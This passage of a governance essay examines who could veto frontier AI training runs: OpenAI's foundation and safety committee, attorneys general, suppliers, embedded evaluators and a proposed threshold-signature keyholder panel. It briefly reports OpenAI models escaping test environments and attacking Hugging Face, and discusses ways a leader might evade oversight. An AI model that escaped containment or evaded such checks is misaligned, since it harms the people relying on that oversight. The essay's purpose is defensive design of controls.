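The foundation might be able to get around this rule by changing the company's board first. Suppose a simple majority of the foundation's board can replace company directors, and that Kolter, Christiano and four of the shared directors want Altman to go. Those six are a majority of the foundation's eleven directors, so they could replace two of his supporters on the company's board and get the six votes needed there. But Altman sits on the foundation's board too, so he would probably learn of the plan before it was complete.

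### The safety committee

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to block the company's actions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, the committee can order extra safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. A separate contract must give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. On these matters, the committee and the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

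Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays to model releases, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. His testimony and the dismissal of Altman in 2023 are both evidence against the view of the consumer advocate Robert Weissman, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. But Kolter also said nobody had pushed back, so the committee's requests are no better a test of a veto than OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

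The people whom the committee overrules could replace its members. The foundation's board decides which of its directors sit on the committee, and the California agreement doesn't limit changes to the membership. Kolter had to be the chair only when the restructuring took effect. His successor only has to be a member of the foundation's board who is not on the company's board. The other directors might also be able to remove Kolter from the foundation's board. OpenAI's nonprofit directors removed Greg Brockman in 2023, although directors of an ordinary Delaware company cannot remove one another.

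To do this, Altman would need five other votes on the foundation's board, and none of the other directors works for him. The committee is therefore much better protected from him than OpenAI's internal safety teams are, but it is not protected from a chief executive who has won over most of the company's board.

The committee's members may also find it hard to disagree with the company's board, because several of them sit on that board. When OpenAI made the committee independent of management in September 2024, its members were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If all four have stayed, Christiano is the fifth member, and three of the five are also company directors.

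The committee also depends on management for much of its information. Kolter can attend all the company's board meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive, but management prepares most of that material. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. It also could not establish whether, before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes from test environments. The foundation could ask for more help, because the company must supply the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. The foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is needed. But the staff would be company employees, who would presumably return to working for Altman afterwards.

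The committee oversees development as well as release, so its approval right may cover a secret training run that never leads to a release. But the published terms mention only the power to halt "the release of models or AI systems". The details are in the contract and a September 2024 board resolution, and OpenAI has published neither.

### What the attorneys general obtained

State attorneys general oversee charities because a charity has no owners to hold its directors to account. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there. OpenAI's mission is to benefit everyone, so its beneficiaries are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state.

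In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the company run the whole business while the nonprofit paid for work in areas such as health and education. The nonprofit would have had no more control than any other minority shareholder. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review in October 2024, and she worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. After they pressed the company, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. They then negotiated detailed conditions and agreed in October 2025 not to oppose the restructuring.

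Neither attorney general held a key in the technical sense. OpenAI could have gone ahead and risked a lawsuit, but the threat of one was enough to change its plan. The nonprofit kept its powers over the company because these two outsiders insisted on it, after OpenAI had proposed to give those powers up.

The main continuing duties in the California agreement have limits that matter for a veto:

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Limit |
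|---|---|---|
| Foundation's control | 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new company mission or weaker Class N rights | The state gets notice, not a right of approval |
| Safety committee | Advance notice of material changes to its authority | No notice of changes to its membership |
| Information | Meetings with foundation directors twice a year and with senior company staff every quarter | OpenAI supplies the information |
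| Outside experts | The foundation pays for experts whom the state hires | Only for reviewing matters that need 21 days' notice |
| Disputes | A San Francisco court decides | No fixed penalties |

The 21 days start only when OpenAI gives a notice that contains all the material facts. OpenAI also can't leave the agreement without California's written consent. Bonta's promise not to object depends on the information OpenAI gave his office being accurate and complete, so he could reconsider if the company had hidden something important. Delaware obtained similar commitments, including advance notice of significant changes in governance.

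Both states also wanted the foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board. Christiano's appointment brought the number to two, although California's text refers to a "current" director, which might mean someone who was already a director in October 2025.

The foundation's board may give up the Class N stock, but the agreement's notice clause does not list that decision by name, even though it is the most important one. It would presumably count as a change of control, but the agreement could easily have made that explicit. The clause also does not require notice of a training run, however large.

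### An official the company cannot dismiss

A director's authority comes from a charter, bylaws or a contract, all of which people connected to the company can change. Voters elect the attorneys general of both states, taxpayers pay them, and state law gives them their powers. Altman and the other foundation directors could not dismiss Bonta or Jennings even if they all agreed. If a leader filled the foundation's board with loyalists, either official could sue the new directors for betraying the mission. If one official retired or lost interest, the other could still sue.

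But no training run has to wait for either attorney general's approval, and a three-week run could be over before they had heard of it. To intervene, an attorney general must first learn that something is wrong, then collect evidence and persuade a judge. Jennings's review of the restructuring took more than a year. Judges can rule within days in an emergency, as the judge in the CBS case did, but only if somebody brings them the evidence.

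This power is therefore more useful for protecting the keyholders than for replacing them. Changing a company's structure requires votes and documents, and a court can often reverse it. An attorney general who watches for such changes can make it much harder for a leader to abolish the safety committee or take away the foundation's right to appoint directors, but the keyholders would still have to stop the run themselves.

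### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Elon Musk, who had given the nonprofit about $38 million, tried to enforce OpenAI's purpose as a private donor. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, thought the attorneys general had been too lenient and said they could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported.

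The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring his claims, and the jury found that he had known about the conduct before 5 August 2021, more than three years before he filed (dates from Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims as untimely (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Fortune (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

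So nobody decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. The result is not evidence that OpenAI kept to its mission. It also doesn't prove that a private lawsuit can never succeed, since a donor who had sued earlier might have won.

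Musk's lawsuit shows how little the public can rely on private parties to enforce a nonprofit's purpose. Most people have no right to sue over how a charity pursues its mission, even if the charity exists to benefit everyone. Musk had the money to fight for years and a claim based on his donations, but he lost before the jury reached the substance of the case. He also owned a competing AI company, so it was hard to separate his concern for the charity from his interest in hurting a rival.

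The case was more useful for uncovering information. It put Kolter, Taylor and others under oath, and without it the public might not know that the safety committee twice asked for a delay. But the testimony came years after most of the events, so keyholders at another company could use disclosures like these, but not in time to stop a run.

### The Hershey Trust in 2002

An attorney general has stopped a controlling shareholder before. Milton Hershey, the American chocolate maker, left control of his company to a trust that supports a school for children from poor families. By 2002 the trust had about 77% of the votes in Hershey Foods but less than a third of the equity. More than half of the trust's money was in that one company, and a fall in its share price could have hurt the school badly. The trustees therefore had a respectable reason when they decided that July to look for a buyer.

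The plan became public in late July and caused an outcry in the town of Hershey, where the company was the main employer. In August, Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, asked a court to stop the trustees from committing to a sale, arguing that it could do lasting harm to the community. The judge granted a temporary order on 4 September, about six weeks after the news broke. The trustees appealed and kept considering bids, including one of about $12.5 billion from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley. On 17 September they voted ten to seven to abandon the sale.

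The trust itself did not protect the company from a sale. Hershey had put his shares in a trust with a fixed purpose, and its trustees chose their own successors, much as OpenAI's foundation directors and Anthropic's trustees do. The trustees decided to sell and had the votes to do it. Neither the employees nor the children at the school could have overruled them. An official whom the trustees could not dismiss asked a judge to block the sale, and the judge agreed.

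Private parties still had little power to challenge the trust afterwards. When the school's alumni association tried to contest a change in how the trust was run, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the association had no right to sue.

A sale is easier to stop than a secret training run. Fisher could read about the planned sale in a newspaper, the trustees needed weeks to collect bids, and they had no wish to defy a court. An attorney general could stop a secret training run at an AI company only if somebody reported it in time and the people operating the machines obeyed the judge.

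### The officials' own interests

Fisher also had a political motive, since the sale was very unpopular and he was running for governor that year, in a race he lost. The trustees said his own office had earlier encouraged them to diversify the trust's investments. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that blocking the sale had cost the trust about $850 million, which could have helped the children the trust was meant to serve. Fisher may still have been right to protect the town, but he was not a neutral guardian of the school.

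California and Delaware had interests of their own in OpenAI. The California agreement begins with praise for the company's thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefits. It commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in the state and requires 21 days' notice of a move. Asianet Newsable, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Altman had personally assured Bonta that OpenAI would stay and grow there. Delaware depends heavily on fees from companies that incorporate there, and *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), from the senator's office, praised the deal partly for strengthening the state's position in corporate governance.

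None of this proves that either official gave way to protect jobs or fees. Both obtained concessions OpenAI had not originally offered. But a state that fears losing a large employer may hesitate to sue it, and the company can exploit that fear without breaking any law. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reports that experts who spoke to CalMatters thought the for-profit company could still end up in charge.

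The officials' lack of technical knowledge may be the greater problem. Their offices mainly employ lawyers, who can recognise an improper share issue but would struggle to distinguish training that gives a model a secret loyalty from ordinary fine-tuning. Delaware hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, who helped it judge whether the deal was fair to the nonprofit. California can make the foundation pay for experts, but only to examine transactions that require notice. If Bonta suspected that a training run was part of a power grab, he would have to find and pay people who could inspect it, then persuade a court to give them access before the run ended.

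## Which outside keyholders would be needed

If a run could not begin without an outside official's key, the official would not have to race to stop it. The company's leader would have to persuade the official to approve the run, and any delay would work against the leader. But an outsider can also be a poor keyholder. A supplier may depend on the company's orders, a rival may want the company to fail, and a government may want the company's machines.

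### Six candidates

Each candidate's suitability depends on whether the leader can dismiss or pay them, whether they can find out what a run is for and answer in time, and what they could do with the key for their own benefit.

| Candidate | Can the leader remove or pay them? | Can they see what a run is for? | Can they answer in time? | What could they gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | No, but a friendly government might replace its head | Only with inspectors on site | Yes, if approvals are its regular work | Political power over the company |
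| Court | No | Only what the parties tell it | Within days, if someone sues | Little |
| Cloud or chip supplier | The company is its customer | It sees the machines better than the purpose | Yes | Better terms, or a lead for its own AI |
| Embedded evaluator | At present the company can end its access | Better than other outsiders | Yes, if on site | Funding, influence or a job |
| Rival AI company | No | Only by learning trade secrets | Yes | A delay to a competitor |
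| Citizens' representative | No, if someone else appoints them | Only with expert help | Yes, if trained and on call | Publicity or favours for a cause |

### Regulators and courts

A regulator that issues licences is the most familiar kind of outside keyholder. In the United States, nobody may operate a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also stations its own inspectors at the plants. These inspectors can see the plant for themselves, and the operator cannot dismiss them. An AI regulator could work the same way if it could hire people able to recognise a suspicious training run, but it would be competing for them with companies that pay far more.

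Regulators are more vulnerable to the government above them. In 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the laws that created both agencies list only a few grounds for removal, such as neglect of duty. A company's chief executive could not have dismissed them, but one with an ally in the White House might be able to get a regulator removed.

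Judges are much harder to remove, but they usually know only what the parties tell them. The American court that approves secret intelligence surveillance hears mostly from the government, and it approved more than 99% of applications between 1979 and 2012. That figure may overstate how compliant the judges were, because the government may have dropped or improved its weakest requests beforehand. Still, a judge who heard only from an AI company's leader would have little other information to check the leader's account against. Courts would be more useful for hearing appeals, removing corrupt keyholders and naming a neutral person to hold a key than for holding one themselves.

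### Suppliers that own shares

A cloud provider could enforce a refusal immediately because it runs the machines. However, the largest providers have invested in the companies they would check.

Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers it loans to help pay the rent. Zinner reports that Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares on 20 November 2026. Google bought about $10 billion, which counted towards $20 billion of financing it had already promised, and AMD bought $2.5 billion. The other buyers in this private sale were NVIDIA, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. Five of the seven buyers already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners.

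The shares carry no vote on general matters, so these suppliers cannot use them to replace Anthropic's board, but they can still lose money if Anthropic does badly. Google's 13.4% stake was worth roughly $200 billion at the offer price, so a 10% fall in the shares after a public refusal would cost it about $20 billion. Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all on compute and infrastructure, so a supplier that blocked a run could risk its own future sales.

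Anthropic could not easily bully a supplier as large as Google, which would survive losing one customer and would have good reason to refuse an obviously criminal request. A supplier like this could therefore use its veto fairly independently of threats, but the profits it shares with Anthropic could still influence it. Google also builds competing models, so it could gain from refusing an honest request. Suppliers already have contractual rights over financing, deliveries and unpaid rent, and a key would add to their bargaining power. Zinner points out that having those rights does not show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic.

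It would be better for suppliers to enforce other people's decisions than to have votes themselves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer notifies a government or an international body before a large run, and the compute provider checks the notice before granting access. The board compares this to the identity checks that banks and airlines already make. In a threshold scheme, the provider would check for the panel's approval and have no discretion.

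The check would have to cover every large provider, because a developer could otherwise rent machines in another country. It would also do little to restrain a company that owns its data centres. Google is its own cloud provider and designs many of its own chips, so its leaders could give orders to the people making the check. For such companies, the lock has to be built into the chip, with the key held outside the company.

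### What evaluators inside companies can do now

Independent evaluators are the outsiders most likely to understand a run. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of them ongoing, "employee-like" access, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

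Access during development matters because a dangerous model may never reach the public. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model miss some of the worst risks, which can arise while a company is using the model internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR, an outside evaluator, access to some internal models in early 2026 for a pilot study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

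Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what falls into them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026, a Ukrainian news report).

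These terms are better than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of the company's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it redacted nothing. Anthropic's right to redact still matters. It withheld most of the evidence behind METR's November assessment, saying it was removing information that could help other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

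OpenAI gives outsiders narrower access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour by the model in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, the sort of run that a key would protect. Its access includes saved versions of the model and monitoring records. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

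But the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

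Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit in which OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish any results about such models. A leader planning a power grab would probably use one of them. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation and can take concerns to it directly. The committee gets much of its information from management, so Transluce's reports give it a valuable second source.

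None of these published terms lets an evaluator stop a run. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. Goodfire has a different sort of tie, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

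Gyges is right about authority, but his claim that the plan looks like an attempt to evade oversight is harder to accept, because six outsiders who can publish make a secret harder to keep. A company that suddenly ended their access would also have to explain why. Their main weakness as a check on a power grab is that, like OpenAI's own testers, they are looking for models that disobey.

Evaluators also lack agreed methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature given the state of the science, because companies do not yet make standard safety claims that anyone can cleanly test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that assessments may have little effect if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. If evaluators held a key, a company would have to take their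 findings into account, but their access and funding would first have to come from someone other than the company. Anthropic set itself a target of 15 December for proposing how governments could support that access and funding.

### Limits agreed between companies

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would move as safeguards improved.

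The suggested measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is eight, and a lower number means better prediction. An outsider could measure it on saved versions of a model during training, which would suit a keyholder deciding whether to renew a licence. But perplexity measures only part of a model's capability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can make it much better at long projects without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still build a more powerful system.

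Such an agreement also needs someone to enforce it. The embedded evaluators, which Amodei has called the key step for verifying promises to slow down, could check the figures but could only report a breach. The companies could threaten to abandon the limits if one of them cheated, though that would punish everyone. A binding version would need a regulator or a panel of keyholders that could withhold compute until a company had shown its safeguards.

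A capability limit would not prevent a power grab with a model just below that limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not whom it serves. Keyholders would need to ask who requested the training run, who would control the resulting model and who could use it without supervision.

### Rivals and citizens

Rival companies understand the technology well enough to watch one another, and they have a motive to do so because they would lose badly if a competitor's leader seized power. But they also have a commercial motive to refuse honest runs. In the United States, competitors who controlled each other's output would risk breaking antitrust law. Rivals' interests can also overlap. Microsoft, for example, owns a large part of OpenAI and bought Anthropic shares in November. Rivals could receive notice of very large runs and complain about them, but they should not have a key.

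A representative of the public has less to gain commercially. If these representatives were citizens chosen by lot, as jurors are, a leader would find it hard to win them over in advance. They would need months of training and their own technical advisers, or they would sign whatever the best-informed person recommended.

Charities and campaign groups have more expertise, but many need donations, and the possible donors include Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's foundation. A group that received or hoped for their money would not be a fully external keyholder, even if nobody ever mentioned its vote.

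### The internet's root key

Outside volunteers already help control a key that protects the internet's Domain Name System, which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. The top level of this system, the root zone, is a list of the servers responsible for endings such as .org and .uk. Since 2010, digital signatures that depend on a single root key have let computers check that nobody has tampered with the list. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps this key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia.

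ICANN normally uses the root key four times a year, in a ceremony that it streams online. The system it set up in 2010 had 21 outside participants, called trusted community representatives. Seven served each of the two sites, and each of these 14 had a physical key to a safe-deposit box containing a smart card. Three of a site's seven cards could activate the device. The other seven representatives held parts of a recovery key, and any five of them could help restore the root key from a backup.

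ICANN chooses the representatives from volunteers in the internet's technical community worldwide. It does not pay them, and it excludes its own staff and the staff of Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone.

To stop the signing at one site, five of its seven representatives would have to refuse. ICANN could then use the other site, so a complete block would take ten of the fourteen. The representatives also cannot veto a particular change to the root zone, because each ceremony uses the root key only to sign about three months' worth of working keys, which Verisign then uses to sign the zone. If the representatives refused for long enough, the signatures would expire and much of the internet would stop working for people whose systems check them, so refusing is too destructive for an ordinary dispute.

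They also could not resist ICANN itself for long, since it selects them and stores their boxes in its own safes. In February 2020 a lock on one of those safes failed, and a locksmith had to drill it open. When the pandemic prevented travel that April, representatives sent their box keys to ICANN and watched the ceremony by video. ICANN produced nine months of signatures instead of three. The arrangement was sensible and the representatives agreed to it, but it gave ICANN's staff all the physical keys they needed for that ceremony.

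The system is good at preventing secret misuse. Outsiders have attended about sixty ceremonies, where staff follow a published script while people watch. An AI company could copy the public record and the spread of keyholders across countries. But it would need a narrower veto that could stop one run without closing the company, and someone other than the company would have to choose the keyholders.

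### A panel of seven

Suppose that a run needs five of seven signatures. The company fills two seats, one with its head of safety and one with a director. Five separate outside bodies fill the others:

- the national AI regulator
- a regulator in an allied country where the company has data centres
- a public fund that employs independent evaluators
- a court, which names a retired judge
- an organisation that draws citizens by lot.

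The safest assumption is that both company holders will sign whatever the leader wants. The leader then needs three outsiders to sign too, and any three outsiders can block the run by refusing. If each outsider has a 10% chance of giving in to the leader, independently of the others, the chance that at least three give in is 0.9%. Honest runs are also rarely blocked. If each outsider wrongly refuses one harmless request in ten, also independently, at least three will refuse the same request 0.9% of the time.

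These odds depend on the number of separate appointers as well as the number of seats. If one body controlled several seats and gave in with the same probability of 0.1, they would change as follows:

| Control of the five outside seats | Chance that the leader gets three signatures |
|---|---|
| Five separate bodies | 0.9% |
| One body controls two seats | 2.8% |
| One body controls three seats | 10% |
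| An ally of the leader controls three seats | 100% |

In the last case, the leader's two seats and the ally's three make five, so the run would go ahead even if both remaining outsiders refused. A body with three seats could also block every legitimate run and demand something in return. Any law that created such a panel would therefore have to consider who controls each seat. If the national government appointed the regulator, controlled the evaluators' budget and ran the lottery for citizens, it would have three of the five outside seats.

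The five outsiders could also reach the threshold without the company. They should not be able to start a run that way, because anyone who captured all five seats would gain control of the machines, which is valuable in itself. The chips should therefore require a separate signature from the company as well as the panel's approval. This gives the leader no new power, since a company can already prevent its own run by not requesting it. Outsiders should not need the company's agreement to refuse a run, demand evidence or replace an outside holder whose term has ended.

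### Terms, pay and silence

Each outsider should serve a single five-year term, with one term ending each year. Members would then not have to please an appointer to win a second term, a pressure that first-term directors in China faced. Even a government that controlled every new appointment would need more than two years to fill three seats, unless members left early. A court should be able to remove a keyholder for bribery or repeated absence, but the company and the appointing body should not. A levy on all companies with very large clusters could pay the panel, with several years' money set aside in advance. Members should not own shares in AI companies or their main suppliers, and should not work for them for some years after leaving the panel.

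The panel's signing key would never have to exist in one place. Each member would have a share of it, and any five shares could together produce a valid signature. To replace a member, five members would have to take part in creating a new set of shares that could not be combined with the old ones. So a leader could not add five loyalists just by announcing that the panel had twelve seats. Members would also have to destroy their old shares, since any five of those could still sign.

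Petrie's chips stop without recent approval because an "off" signal can't reliably reach hidden, shielded chips. A keyholder's silence should likewise count as a refusal. Otherwise, a leader could get around keyholders by cutting off their communications or waiting until they were ill. Keyholders who were merely unreachable would rarely block a request. If each outsider were unreachable 5% of the time and everyone else approved, three would be missing for about one request in 860. Deputies named in advance by the same outside bodies would make such blocks even rarer.

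A licence could last a week, so a three-week run would need three approvals. If the panel learned something alarming after the first approval, the machines would run for at most another seven days. Petrie also suggests licences that last for days, to allow time for repairs if a network fails.

A company that serves hundreds of millions of people would also need a standing allowance of capacity for customers, so that they did not lose service when a keyholder was missing. A leader could divert that capacity to a private AI workforce, so evaluators on site would have to check who was using it.

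### Delay and secrecy

If the panel took three days to decide and the company asked only when everything was ready, a three-week run would take 24 days instead of 21. A company that asked three days early would lose no time. Badly prepared requests and arguments over evidence would be a greater burden, and no company would want to bear it alone while its rivals ran without needing approval. In his commentary on Anthropic's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz concludes that the company will host evaluators on its own but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. The law would probably have to require every company with a large enough cluster to use the panel.

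More people with access also means more chances of a leak. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its paid accounts for public models, and that in May others tried to reach internal data through a system METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but considers both incidents near-misses. An organisation that held part of a key to frontier compute would attract more capable attackers, including foreign intelligence services.

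Most panel members would need to know who had asked for the run, its size and purpose, and who would have access to the result, but not the model's technical secrets. The evaluators could examine the technical evidence on the company's premises and report their findings to the other members. Some tests could use confidential computing, in which the company and an evaluator both inspect a program, run it on data they keep hidden from each other, and learn only the result. The UN board cautions that confidential computing is unlikely to withstand every attack a state could make.

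Secrecy would still be risky, because the less the other members saw, the more they would depend on the evaluators. A leader who deceived the evaluators might then get everyone's signature. The panel should therefore be able to send in a second team of evaluators of its own choosing.

### Holders who want something for themselves

An outsider might refuse to approve an honest run in order to get money, publicity or a change in company policy. Blocking a run takes three refusals, so no outsider could do this alone, but three members with a common cause could. Members should give written reasons for each refusal, which a judge could review within days. The judge should be able to remove a member who was abusing the veto, but not to approve the run in the panel's place, because one person could then give an approval that otherwise takes five panel members.

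A hostile government is much harder to guard against. If it sided with the leader, it could threaten keyholders, charge them with crimes or repeal the law that created the panel. If it wanted the machines for itself, it could seize the data centres. The public key wired into the chips would delay the government in either case, because officials who took the buildings would still need five valid shares and the company's signature. But they could arrest the people who held the shares or could sign for the company, or order new chips without the lock.

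To block a run that the company's own government supported, the panel would need at least three outsiders who lived abroad and had foreign appointers. The panel described here has one. A country with leading AI companies is unlikely to give foreigners a veto over its own industry, except perhaps under a treaty that gave it the same power over theirs. Without such a treaty, a panel could be a strong check on a leader acting alone or with a few allies in government, but it would be a weak check on one supported by the whole executive branch. The country's courts, legislature and voters would have to resist that leader instead.

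### What insiders should do

The company's two seats are still worth having, even though the calculations treat them as lost. An internal keyholder can warn the outsiders when a request is misleading and tell them which tests to demand and which engineers to interview. Without that help, outsiders who deal with the company once a month would learn its habits slowly, and mostly from the leader.

Dismissing an internal keyholder could also alert the panel. If the company replaced its head of safety, the panel would approve no new run until it had spoken privately with the person who had left. The leader could still dismiss anyone, but the person who knew most about the run would then talk to the panel's five members, who could stop it.
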